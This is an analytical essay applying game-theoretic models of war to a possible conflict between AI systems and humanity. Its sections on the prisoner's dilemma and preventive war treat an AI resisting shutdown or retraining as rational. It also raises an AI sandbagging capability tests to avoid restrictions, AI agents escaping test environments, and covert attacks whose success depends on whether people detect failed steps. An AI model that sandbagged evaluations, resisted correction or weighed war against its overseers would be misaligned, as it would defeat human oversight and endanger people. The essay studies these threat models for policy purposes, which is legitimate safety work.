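In *Information, Power, and War*, Reed (2003) uses a simple bargaining game and data on states to conclude that each side knows least about the other when the two are near parity, and that this makes militarized conflict more likely.

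Researchers can't observe how two governments privately judged their chances in a war, so they have to infer uncertainty from something visible, such as the ratio of the two states' capabilities. In *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, Bas and Schub (2016) consider that ratio an imprecise measure of uncertainty, and the indexes used to calculate it also have flaws. They built a different measure that accounts for other states that might join a war, and found that greater uncertainty is associated with less conflict.

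In Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017), the estimated probability of conflict falls from 15.6 to 9.7 percent when uncertainty across the whole system of states rises from the 10th percentile to the 90th. The expected number of new conflicts a year falls from around 11 to less than 1. The first drop is about two-fifths and the second is more than nine-tenths, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The explanation is that leaders become cautious when they cannot tell who would join the war and on which side.

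The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because uncertainty is different from disagreement. If both sides think each has a 50% chance of winning, the outcome is as uncertain as possible, but they agree on the odds, and the bargaining range is as wide as it would be at any other probability. Fearon adds that the range widens if the sides dislike gambling. Parity could therefore make both sides more cautious but also make it easier for them to disagree about who would win, so it might raise or lower the risk of conflict overall.

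This caution depends on third parties, so it is less relevant to a war between AI and all of humanity than to a world with several AI systems and many governments. In that world, an AI considering an attack would have to guess which of the others would join in.

### Should confidence on one side worry the other?

One weakness of mutual optimism as an explanation for war is that each side ought to wonder why the other is so confident. Fearon lists three reasons why two sides might expect different results from the same war. Emotion, such as national pride, might bias their leaders. The world is complicated, so their analysts might reach different conclusions from the same facts. Or each side might know something the other does not. Only this third reason, private information, is compatible with full rationality, because fully rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate.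 But if a rival's confidence comes from private information, its willingness to fight is evidence of what it knows.

Fey and Ramsay (2007) prove this idea in *Mutual Optimism and War* and introduce the proof with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both then agree to play, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins a point from the lower. A naive Alice would play with a 4 or more, since she would probably win. But Bob reasons the same way, so if he agrees to play he must have at least a 4, and the best Alice can do with a 4 is tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 can now at best tie, which leaves only a 6. Two sixes would tie and both players would lose the fee, so neither agrees to play, whatever they roll.

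If secret reports on troops and allies replace the dice, the same reasoning rules out war from mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay show that this holds for any game in which the two sides start from the same beliefs before they receive their private information, war is common knowledge when it happens, and either side can choose a settlement instead of war. The result still holds with some irrationality, such as leaders who ignore bad news, but it can fail if the two sides start from different beliefs.

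AI and humanity might not meet any of these conditions. Goldstein expects them to analyse data in quite different ways, and even people don't reliably agree when they share their evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, says that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how risky it will be. Common knowledge might also be missing, because an AI could attack covertly, and humanity cannot learn anything from an attacker's confidence if it does not know that it is under attack.

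The condition about settlements has drawn the most criticism. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that it lets one side impose peace on an opponent that would strictly prefer to fight. They also show that in a version of the standard model where the satisfied side can always keep talking, that side never has to concede anything, because its opponent cannot fight without its consent. This is a strange way to describe a crisis between states, and it is even stranger for AI, because a company does not need a system's permission to shut it down and the system would not wait for permission to escape.

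Slantchev and Tarar show how optimism can lead to war between rational sides when one makes a final offer without knowing how strong the other is. For example, an AI might know whether its chance of winning is 70 percent or 30 percent, while humanity thinks the two are equally likely. If d is 0.2, the strong AI will accept no less than 0.56, but the weak one will accept 0.24. If humanity offers 0.56, it avoids war and keeps 0.44. If it offers 0.24, it keeps 0.76 when the AI is weak, but when the AI is strong there is a war, which is worth 0.24 to humanity. The low offer is worth 0.50 on average, so humanity does better by making it, even though it knows the offer carries a 50 percent chance of war.

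In this example, humanity will take the gamble if it thinks the chance that the AI is strong is below about 62 percent. If the AI's possible chances of winning were 95 and 85 percent, humanity would gamble only below about 29 percent. The danger grows as the strengths that humanity considers possible get further apart, and they can be further apart in the middle of the scale than at the ends. This again supports a broad peak in risk around parity, as long as the cost of war stays the same.

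In a later paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) use models in which either side can start a war. They show that in these models war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. Much of the dispute is about what counts as mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay never denied that private information matters, and that is the important point for AI.

Private information about costs has no such link to parity. Fearon shows that two sides can agree on each side's chance of winning and still go to war because one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer. If the AI side's chance of winning, p, rises, it can demand more, but humanity is willing to concede just as much more, so the AI side chooses to run the same risk of war.

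### Reasons to keep the other side guessing

Two sides could in principle avoid a war caused by secrets by sharing what they know, but each may gain by hiding or distorting the truth. In July 1914, Russia warned that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Fearon explains that German leaders gave the warning little weight because they knew Russia would have said the same thing if it were bluffing. States also hide their real strengths when revealing them would help an enemy prepare.

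*Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, an article in the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science*, models two sides that have no secrets at the start. Each decides how much to invest in its military, and each does better if it keeps the other uncertain of the amount, even though this creates a risk of war. So uncertainty about strength may appear even where none existed before.

An AI that wanted to avoid new restrictions would have a similar reason to do badly on tests of dangerous skills, which would lead people to underestimate p. Humanity would have reason to conceal some of its ways of detecting and shutting down a hostile system, which could lead the AI to overestimate p. Both kinds of secrecy can push the AI's estimate of p above humanity's, and a large enough gap eliminates the bargaining range.

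### Why an AI's chances would be hard to judge

Goldstein gives seven reasons to think that a war with AI would be unusually hard to predict. Tests of AI are often flawed, and nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice exam into a chance of victory. The two sides might fight mainly over information and computer networks, which has little precedent. They would also have different weaknesses, since a biological weapon does nothing to a machine. And there would be no earlier war between them to learn from.

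The other reasons concern how AI systems work. Systems learn their strategies in training rather than having people program them, so people have little insight into how a system would fight. Systems that behave predictably in tests may act unexpectedly in new situations. They may also make decisions far faster than people can, which could affect a war in ways that are hard to foresee.

All this makes victory hard to estimate, but as Goldstein acknowledges, the two sides could find it equally hard and both settle on 0.5. He therefore adds reasons why their estimates might diverge. The two sides would reason differently and have incentives to bluff, and he also expects people to be overconfident. Many assume that AI will never be more than a docile tool, so they would in effect put their own chance of victory at 1.

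That kind of overconfidence would move the danger away from parity. If d is 0.2, the people in charge put p at zero, and the AI judges its chances correctly, war becomes possible once the true value of p passes 0.25. The gap between the two estimates keeps growing as p rises, through parity and beyond, until something changes people's minds.

In *Are You Certain?*, Schub describes a related error, in which leaders and their advisers treat their information as more precise than it is. This is most common when the officials who run a state's diplomacy have no part in the estimates, and when leaders have no combat experience. In a war against AI, even leaders who had seen combat would have no experience of fighting such an opponent.

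The AI might also be overconfident. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, by the research group Epoch AI (November 2026), reports tests in which models preferred their own output to better work by people. Judging a report is very different from judging a war, but a system that overrates its own work could also overrate its chances of winning a war.

### What an AI would have to match

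AI could reach parity with humanity in at least three senses. It could match one human expert, every expert in every field, or the collective power of the world's states, which have armies, factories and control of the electricity that AI runs on. Capability tests mostly measure the first two, but power, and therefore p, depends on the third.

Experts place even closely related milestones far apart. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of labour only by 2116. The survey dates from 2023, so its forecasts are old. The 69-year gap suggests respondents thought machines might be able to do every job long before they did so everywhere, although question wording also affects the answers.

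An AI that equalled every human expert could therefore still be far from parity. Another might be worse than experts in most fields but still dangerous if it excelled at breaking into the systems that control electricity or weapons. An AI's power can also grow without its capability improving. If companies and governments put an existing system in charge of more factories, networks and weapons, p goes up. Shutting it down would do more harm because people have come to depend on it, so d may rise too. In the bargaining model, a higher d makes disagreement less likely to cause a war.

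### Capability in late 2026

In some fields, AI has already gone well beyond most experts. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a relative of the famous P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. On December 2, Anthropic posted a paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, another question that had defeated mathematicians for decades. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) describes the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

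AI's record on ordinary professional work is more mixed. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the measure, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. About a year later, the best score was 41.3 percent, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic (November 2026), *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Despite this large improvement, the model still fell short of the professional standard on most projects.

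In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

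A single figure for "AI capability" hides these differences. AI passed most experts some time ago by the standard of open problems in mathematics, but it has not caught up by Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. A curve of risk against capability needs one number for capability, so where "roughly human level" falls on the curve depends largely on the choice of tests.

### Why a score is not a chance of winning

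None of these results can be converted into a value for p. They measure how often a system completes an assigned task, usually with nobody trying to stop it. In a war, the opponent reacts, and the outcome depends on how separate successes and failures combine.

Suppose an AI attempts a ten-step attack and succeeds at each step 46 percent of the time, the rate in OpenAI's research tasks. Assuming the attempts are independent, the attack works about 0.04 percent of the time if a single failure exposes the plan, and about 98 percent of the time if failures go unnoticed and the AI can try each step ten times. An AI with the same score could therefore have almost no chance of winning or be nearly certain to win, depending on how well people detect failed attempts and how quickly they respond.

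Tests also become less useful as models improve. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Two systems with the same near-perfect score might have very different chances of winning a fight.

Current systems probably still have a very low p, since they depend on data centres and power supplies that people control. But in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported that December. It is therefore no longer safe to call current systems low-power, if that means humans can reliably control them. Even so, a system may escape its owner's control for a while without coming close to defeating humanity.

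Uneven capabilities also give both sides reason to be optimistic. An AI could point to its proofs and its record of breaking into computers, while people could point to the freelance projects it failed and their ownership of the power stations. Both would have good evidence, and it would be hard to say how much each item should affect an estimate of p.

Mutual optimism therefore predicts the most danger where the two sides' estimates differ most, provided that war does not become much less damaging to them elsewhere on the scale. The danger could span a broad range of capability, with parity near one edge of that range or outside it. If people keep dismissing AI after it has become powerful, the worst disagreement would come when p is already well above one half. If a serious but limited clash showed both sides what the other could do, their estimates might converge, and they could then be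 equally capable with little risk of a war over who would win.

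## A gap between power and benefits

Two sides can agree exactly on who would probably win a war and still fight if one of them holds much less than it could win by force. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) models how this happens. In the model, the danger comes from a gap between a side's power and its benefits, meaning its share of what both sides want. An AI system might become powerful while owning nothing, so the size of this gap could be a better guide to the danger than parity between AI and humanity.

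### Bargaining with a dissatisfied state

In Powell's model, two states bargain over a territory. The challenger holds a share q and would win a war with probability p, which both states know. The states take turns proposing a new division, and the one that receives an offer can accept it, make a counteroffer, or attack. The winner of a war takes all the territory, but fighting has a cost for both states. Each state knows its own cost, but knows only that the other's is between zero and the value of the whole territory, with every amount equally likely.

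A state is dissatisfied if it would rather fight than keep its present share. The challenger is dissatisfied when p minus its cost of fighting is greater than q. Only one state can be dissatisfied at a time, because they cannot both expect to gain from a war that is costly to each. If the satisfied state knew the challenger's cost, it would offer the challenger just enough to prevent war.

The satisfied state does not know the challenger's cost of fighting, so it has to gamble, as humanity does when it faces an AI of unknown strength. Suppose the challenger holds 20 percent of the territory and has a 70 percent chance of winning a war. If the satisfied state offers it 40 percent in total, the challenger will attack if its cost of fighting is below 30 percent of the territory's value, so the chance of war is 30 percent. That is the best offer for a satisfied state whose own cost is 40 percent.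 A state with a cost of 80 percent would offer more and run only a 10 percent risk. A state with no cost would leave the challenger with its current 20 percent and run a 50 percent risk.

Averaged over all the possible costs, the chance of war is

(p − q) − (p − q)²

when the challenger's power exceeds its share by no more than one half. For larger gaps, the chance stays at 25 percent. If q is larger than p, the other state is the one that may be dissatisfied, and the same formula applies to q − p.

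The 25 percent ceiling has no special meaning, because it depends on the range of costs that Powell chose. But whatever the spread of costs, war is least likely when the division of benefits matches the division of power, provided that neither state enjoys taking risks. If fighting always costs at least a certain amount, small gaps between the two are safe too.

### When parity is safe

The table applies the formula to a challenger that holds very little and to one that holds half.

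| Challenger's chance of winning (p) | Chance of war if it holds 5 percent | Chance of war if it holds 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 19% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 25% |

Balance-of-power theory, which holds that equality keeps the peace, fits only the right-hand column. Parity is safe there because the two states also share the benefits equally. The opposing school, which includes Organski and Blainey, expects peace when one side is far stronger. In the model, this is true if the stronger side already has nearly all the benefits, as in the first row of the middle column. In the last row of that column, the stronger side has almost none, and the chance of war is at its highest.

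Powell traces the disagreement to two opposing effects. As a state gets weaker, it becomes more willing to accept a given demand, but its opponent also demands more. Each school stresses one effect and neglects the other. Large gaps in power could still look peaceful in historical data if strong states have usually taken most of the benefits already. Equally powerful states would then look dangerous because many of them had only recently become equal and still divided the benefits according to the old balance of power.

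This result differs from Fearon's finding that the chance of war does not depend on the balance of power, because the two models treat the earlier division differently. In Fearon's model, one state seizes something and its opponent must accept the loss or fight, so the earlier division protects neither of them. In Powell's model, the earlier division stands until the states agree to change it or one of them attacks. Once the gap exceeds one half, every satisfied state offers a concession that grows exactly as fast as p, so power has no further effect on the chance of war, as in Fearon's model.

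Powell suggests that the gap may partly explain why historical studies of parity disagree, since they generally examine how war relates to the distribution of power but not to the distribution of benefits. Benefits are hard to include because nobody has a good measure of how much each state values what it has.

### Dissatisfied states and slow institutions

Power transition theory also gives dissatisfaction a large role, but it requires a challenger to have reached parity as well. In Powell's model, dissatisfaction depends on the distribution of power (p), the distribution of benefits (q) and the cost of fighting, so parity is unnecessary. A state with a 20 percent chance of winning and 2 percent of the benefits may well prefer war, while one with half of the power and half of the benefits will not. The dominant state can also be dissatisfied, if it has conceded more than the balance of power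 required.

Powell's states can redraw the border whenever they both agree to. In *A Theory of Power Wars*, Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020) begin by assuming that they can't, because peacetime institutions fix each side's share. They call this share political power (q here) and the chance of winning a war military power (p here). Institutions tend to lag behind changes in strength. For example, constitutional amendments often need large majorities, and groups that lose formal power may keep their informal influence. A war can quickly change both the institutions and that influence.

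In the simplest version of their model, both sides know the current cost of a war, which varies at random between zero and the value of the whole prize. The under-represented side attacks if the cost is lower than p − q, so the chance of war equals this gap. With q at 0.05, the chance is 45 percent at parity and 90 percent when p is 0.95. Powell's formula gives about 25 percent in both cases. The whole difference comes from offers, because if the satisfied state in Powell's model could offer nothing, the chance of war there would also equal the gap. Bargaining therefore prevents many wars even when one side is guessing what the other will accept.

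Herrera and colleagues then have the two sides consider future rounds. An indecisive war gives the winner more political and military power for the next round, so the sides may have a reason to fight even without an initial gap. In another version, the sides can bargain over the current prize, but war remains possible because they cannot make binding agreements about their future power. Herrera and colleagues consider equal military power combined with very unequal political power potentially explosive. An AI that reached parity while still owning nothing would be in this position.

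Their evidence comes from 325 pairs of neighbouring countries between 1960 and 2011. They measure each country's military power by its share of the pair's troops, and its political power by its share of the pair's combined economic output. Going from no mismatch between the two to the largest possible one multiplies the odds of a new conflict by about nine, or by eight to twelve with various controls. This implies that a mismatch of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 1.5.

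These are correlations, and Herrera and colleagues leave causation to later work. The danger of war may itself cause a mismatch, for example by prompting a rapid arms build-up. Economic output is also an odd measure of political power, since it helps pay for armies.

Their example from civil war shows why a gap can be hard to close. The Houthis, a movement in Yemen, had far more military than political power when they began a civil war in 2014. The government also faced separatists in the south, so a concession to either group would have angered the other. A government dealing with several AI systems, or with an AI and the people whose jobs it threatened, could face a similar problem.

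### Britain and the United States around 1900

The standard example of a gap that closed peacefully is Britain's treatment of the United States around 1900. The American economy had outgrown Britain's, but Britain still had the larger navy and a strong position in the Americas. In 1895 the United States demanded that Britain submit a border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and Britain eventually agreed. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America. Two years later, the British member of a tribunal on the Alaskan border sided with the Americans against Canada. Britain also cut back its naval forces in the region.

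On Powell's account, Britain behaved as a satisfied state should, giving the rising power enough to make war pointless. Others put more weight on Britain's troubles elsewhere. It was fighting a war in South Africa for part of this period and worrying about the German navy, so it could not risk making another enemy. A third explanation is that the two countries shared a language and had similar political institutions. Power transition theorists add that the United States broadly accepted the international order Britain had built, so it did not want much.

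All of these conditions were present at once, so we cannot tell from this case which ones kept the peace. Humans could also make concessions to an AI, and might feel pressure to do so if they had human rivals to worry about, but they could not count on a common culture or modest demands. Britain's concessions were also fairly safe, because a canal in Central America did not help the United States invade England. Conceding computing power to an AI could directly help it defeat the people who supplied it.

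### An AI that owns nothing

Under present law, AI systems are property and cannot own anything. An AI might still get a little of what it wants from the way its owner uses it, so suppose q is 0.05. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, the AI side can expect 0.8p from fighting, which is more than 0.05 when p exceeds 0.0625, or one chance in sixteen. An AI could therefore prefer war to the existing arrangement long before parity, even when it would very likely lose.

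That figure assumes the AI is neutral about risk. If having four times as much were only twice as good for it, the threshold would rise to 0.25. An AI that expected its owner to shut it down soon would have less to lose, so its threshold would be closer to zero.

Passing the threshold is a reason to renegotiate rather than go to war, because both sides still prefer some deals to fighting. At p = 0.1, humanity would only have to raise the AI side's share from 0.05 to just over 0.08.

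War becomes likely only if something prevents the deal. Humans might not know how much the AI would accept, or might not believe that such a weak system was dissatisfied. Even if they wanted to make the concession, an AI cannot legally own what they gave it. And the AI would have little reason to trust people who could lawfully take everything back.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Salib and Goldstein argue that these obstacles would make conflict between humans and misaligned AI the default. A company whose system shares 40 percent of its goals would do better to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The system would expect this and resist, because it could not pursue its own goals after being shut down or retrained. They model this as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other.

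| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A human attack is anything that stops the AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown, retraining and total control. If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If they attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Any payoffs in the same order would give the same result. The threat of legal punishment would not deter the AI, because it already expects the worst that humans can do to it.

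War breaks out here because striking first is so profitable. Peace produces 6,000 in total, and no division of 6,000 can give both sides more than the 5,000 that each could get from a surprise attack. The kind of gap that Powell describes is not the cause, since the two sides share the benefits of peace equally and at parity their power and benefits would match. An AI under present law would face that gap as well as the incentive to strike first, because its owner does not offer it anything like an equal share.

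### How rights could change the game

One response would be to protect AI systems from the worst treatment, for example by banning their deletion, but Salib and Goldstein think this would be too fragile. It could work with the payoffs above if humans still made the AI work for them but treated it well enough that it did better by obeying than by rebelling. But suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would then have to leave the AI with more than 1,000 to stop it from rebelling and keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to ignoring the AI, and 3,999 is not enough for both. Such protections also take from humans whatever they give to the AI, so the AI would expect humans to withdraw them later.

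Salib and Goldstein propose instead to give AI systems rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Courts can enforce ordinary trades, although a contract not to start a war would be worthless because the winner could destroy the courts. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Property rights would let it keep what it earned, and the right to sue would stop people from threatening to destroy it if it refused their terms.

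In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack. Trade also raises the total above 10,000, so there is now enough for both sides to prefer peace. As evidence from human conflicts, Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

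Attacking remains the best reply to an attack, even with these rights. But the rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which either peace or war can be stable, depending on what each side expects of the other. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights before AI is dangerous, as a sacrifice that shows humans intend to cooperate.

### Are the payoffs right?

The original dilemma depends on how well a surprise attack works. If success is worth 5,000 and failure nothing, attacking a peaceful side is better than peace only if the attack succeeds more than 60 percent of the time. If neither side could reach that success rate, the game would already be a stag hunt, even without new rights. If only humans could reach it, they would still attack, and an AI that expected this might still do better by fighting back. At parity, a surprise attack's chance of success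 could be high or low.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many conflicts and is the hardest kind to escape, so a remedy that works there should be useful elsewhere. That is a good reason to study the prisoner's dilemma, but it does not show that conflict is the default.

The value they place on trade is also open to question. Their count of 1,667 trades treats a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. They say that dropping this assumption would generally just require more trades, but it can mean that no number is enough. If each trade were worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, the total could never exceed 3,000. The total can pass 5,000 only if the loss per trade is below 0.06 percent.

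That is possible if the two sides trade often enough, and Salib and Goldstein expect many billions of agreements. Suppose each side's annual gain from trade is 5 percent of what it could get from a surprise attack. Peace is then worth more than attacking only to a side that discounts the future by less than about 5 percent a year, including the discount for the chance that the other side will attack first. The gain from attacking would also grow as trade made the world richer, whereas in the example it stays at 5,000. Trade can keep the peace only as long as humans have something to sell that AI would buy.

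### Would trade make AI stronger?

An AI with property could buy weapons, political influence or the means to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein reply that this increases the overall danger only in a narrow case, where the AI starts with moderate power, uses its rights to gain more, and becomes so strong that it neither fears a war nor needs trade. They argue that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst the rights delay the conflict. They admit that a delayed war could be much worse for humans, who might have had some chance of winning the earlier one.

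This reply relies on the prisoner's dilemma. If war was not otherwise likely, rights that strengthen an AI could create a danger instead of postponing one. Salib and Goldstein also argue that it is safe to give rights to low-power systems, but they classify any system that could threaten humanity if it had a little more money as moderate-power. This makes their claim true almost by definition, and it does not help a government that cannot tell which kind it has.

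Their stronger answer is to attach duties to the rights. They would not give AI a right to improve itself, to copy itself freely or to keep its activities private. The law could also forbid it to invest in weapons or political influence, and require it to record how it uses computing power. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped the AI to escape control, even if the violation had not yet hurt anyone. Fines could deter an AI that has property to lose. This seems workable while courts can still seize an AI's assets, but it would become less so as the AI's power approached that of the governments behind those courts.

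They also suggest that humans make it less worthwhile for an AI to attack them. An off switch that worked only some of the time would help, and so would a system that could cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. In the bargaining model, the switch would lower p and the threat to chip production would raise d. Both would make the AI more willing to accept a small share.

### Would the deals be good for humans?

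A deal can be better than war and still leave people much worse off than they are now. In the same example, the bargaining range at parity leaves humanity with 0.40 to 0.60 of the pot, compared with 0.95 before. The pot would have to grow to between 1.6 and 2.4 times its original size for humanity to have as much as it started with.

Salib and Goldstein think that growth on this scale is possible. Trade with AI could bring medical advances and much higher productivity, and people might earn good money doing work that would be a wasteful use of AI's time. But they worry that people may be unable to retrain fast enough. The gains might also go mainly to the owners of data centres, who would have the most to sell. Other people could gain little from this trade and still be harmed by what a misaligned AI did with the computing power it bought.

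Such a settlement could be excellent compared with a war but still a very large loss compared with not building misaligned AI of this strength. Salib and Goldstein accept that a ban on such systems might be wise if it were feasible, but their proposal is for a world in which companies build them anyway.

### Where the gap puts the danger

If the gap between power and benefits causes war, the shape of the risk curve depends on what institutions do as AI grows stronger. Suppose they leave the AI side with 0.05 of the benefits. In Powell's model, the chance of war then rises from zero when the AI side's power, p, is 0.05 to nearly its maximum at parity, and stays there as p rises further. In the simplest model by Herrera and colleagues, where nobody can make an offer, the chance of war keeps rising past parity, so neither curve peaks there.

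If institutions kept the AI's share of the benefits within 0.1 of its power, the chance of war in Powell's model would never exceed 9 percent. This peace would not necessarily be good for humanity, which would hold very little by the end. The risk of war would peak at parity if humans conceded almost nothing until AI was their equal and then quickly gave it a matching share. If they acted earlier, the peak would be earlier and lower. But if companies gave an AI control of far more than its power could win, humans would become the dissatisfied side and might use force to take back control.

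All these curves are based on the assumption, which Powell makes explicitly, that a concession changes only the division of benefits. That assumption is doubtful for AI. Giving an AI more computing power would raise its share of the benefits, but it could also raise its chance of winning a war, so each concession might open a new gap between power and benefits.

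## Fear of a rising rival

A concession that makes the other side stronger is one example of a wider problem. Two sides may find a division that suits them both today, but if one will be much stronger next year, nothing will stop it from demanding more then. The side that expects to grow weaker may therefore prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. Political scientists call this preventive war. Of the commitment problems, this one is the most clearly relevant to AI, because AI systems keep improving.

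Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, traces the motive for preventive war to leaders who see their state's military power declining relative to a rival's and fear what will follow. He expects the motive to be stronger when the decline is fast, when the state will end up far behind, when a later war seems likely, and when the state could win now at an acceptable cost. Levy distinguishes prevention from pre-emption, in which a side attacks because it expects its enemy to attack very soon. He classes Israel's 1967 attack on Egyptian airfields as pre-emptive and its 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as preventive.

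### Fear of a worse peace

Fearon argues that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. People often assume instead that it expects the rival to attack later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but control of so much oil would have given it a great deal of leverage over a country that depended on oil. Humans could have the same worry about an AI that never attacked anyone but was strong enough to get its way in every negotiation.

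The rising side would like to promise restraint, because the promise would prevent war if the other side believed it. But both sides know that it will have no reason to keep its word once it is stronger. They can therefore fight even if neither is mistaken about anything and they agree exactly on p, now and in the future, so better information would not prevent this kind of war, although it would help with mutual optimism.

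Fearon points out that the declining side cannot make a credible commitment either. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken, and it would have no need to fight now. But when the time comes, it will lose less by giving way than by fighting, so the rival has no reason to believe the threat.

### When war now beats any deal

A simplified version of the models in Fearon and Powell (2006) shows roughly when a rise in power is large enough to cause war. Suppose that humanity and the AI side divide a pot worth 1 in each of N periods. The AI side's chance of winning a war is p1 now and p2 from the next period on. The winner of a war takes the whole pot in the current period and every later one. War costs each side a fixed amount, and the two amounts sum to C.

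War now is worth N(1 − p1) to humanity, less its own cost. If humanity waits, the most it can get in the present period is the whole pot, which is worth 1. From the next period on, the AI side can expect (N − 1)p2 from a war, less its own cost, so it will not accept a total below that. Out of the remaining N − 1 pots, humanity can therefore count on at most (N − 1)(1 − p2), plus the cost that the AI side saves by not fighting. Humanity prefers war now to any deal it could believe in when

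N(1 − p1) − humanity's cost > 1 + (N − 1)(1 − p2) + the AI side's cost

which simplifies to

(N − 1)p2 − N p1 > C

The table uses five periods, a p2 of 0.9 and a cost of 0.25 for each side, so C is 0.5.

| AI side's chance of winning now (p1) | (N − 1)p2 − N p1 | Value of war now to humanity | Value of the best believable deal | Humanity prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 4.25 | 1.65 | War |
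| 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.25 | 1.65 | War |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.65 | The deal |

The best deal is worth the same in every row because it depends on how strong the AI side will be later, but humanity's prospects in a war change from row to row. Humanity prefers war whenever p1 is below 0.62, and it has most to gain from war when the AI side is weakest. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the motive for preventive war can be strongest well before parity, if people see the rise coming.

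### Why parity has no special place

Part of this pattern comes from the set-up, since an AI that goes from 0.1 to 0.9 gains more than one that goes from 0.5 to 0.9. If the AI side instead gains 0.2 wherever it starts, the left side of the condition is 0.7 when p1 is 0.1 and 0.3 when p1 is 0.5, so humanity would attack the weak AI and make a deal with the equally strong one. The rest of the difference arises because a weak side has little to give up today in return for peace.

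That first transfer matters less as the number of periods grows. In Powell's version, the periods are endless and war destroys a share d of every pot. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the starting level of p stops mattering, and the declining side fights when p is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). With d at 0.2, this limit is 0.25, the same as for disagreement about p.

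Kim and Morrow also give parity no special importance, and they are more sceptical that shifts in power cause war at all. In their model, war results from differences in how the two states evaluate changing risks, and the prospect of a shift alone gives neither state a reason to fight. A rising state is generally more willing to fight the more it likes taking risks.

The simple condition also assumes that the rise will come in the next period, so humanity has to fight now or lose its chance. If the rise is ten years away, humanity can keep taking most of the pot and decide later. Levy similarly argues in a footnote to his 1987 article that a state with an enormous advantage over a weak but growing rival faces no immediate threat and has less reason to attack. The motive to attack should therefore be strongest just before the fastest part of the rise, however powerful AI is at that point.

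### Gradual rises and sudden jumps

Powell describes a model from an unpublished 1996 paper by Fearon, in which two states bargain over territory that is a source of military power. In each round, the rising state asks for a little more territory, always the most that the other would give up rather than fight. As long as small concessions make only small changes to p, the two never go to war.

The declining side can still lose everything under this kind of peace. Suppose that a state's chance of winning always equals its share of the territory, that the damage from a war to the declining state would equal what the whole territory is worth in one round, and that each state values the next round at 90 percent of the present one. Powell's equations then imply that the rising state takes another 1 percent of the territory every round. If it starts with 5 percent, it owns everything after 95 rounds,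 without a war.

War becomes possible again if a small concession makes p jump, as the loss of a mountain pass might. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size is enough if both states are patient. Powell traces this to Fearon's treatment of the cost of war as a fixed amount, which becomes trivial next to an endless stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a share d of the benefits, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), or 0.25 when d is 0.2. Powell doubts that geography often produces jumps that large.

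Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI's power to shift. Models improve predictably with more data and computing power. They sometimes acquire an ability suddenly as they grow. And AI systems increasingly help to improve AI, which could make progress self-reinforcing. He considers sudden gains among the most dangerous shifts, because bargaining can keep up with gradual change.

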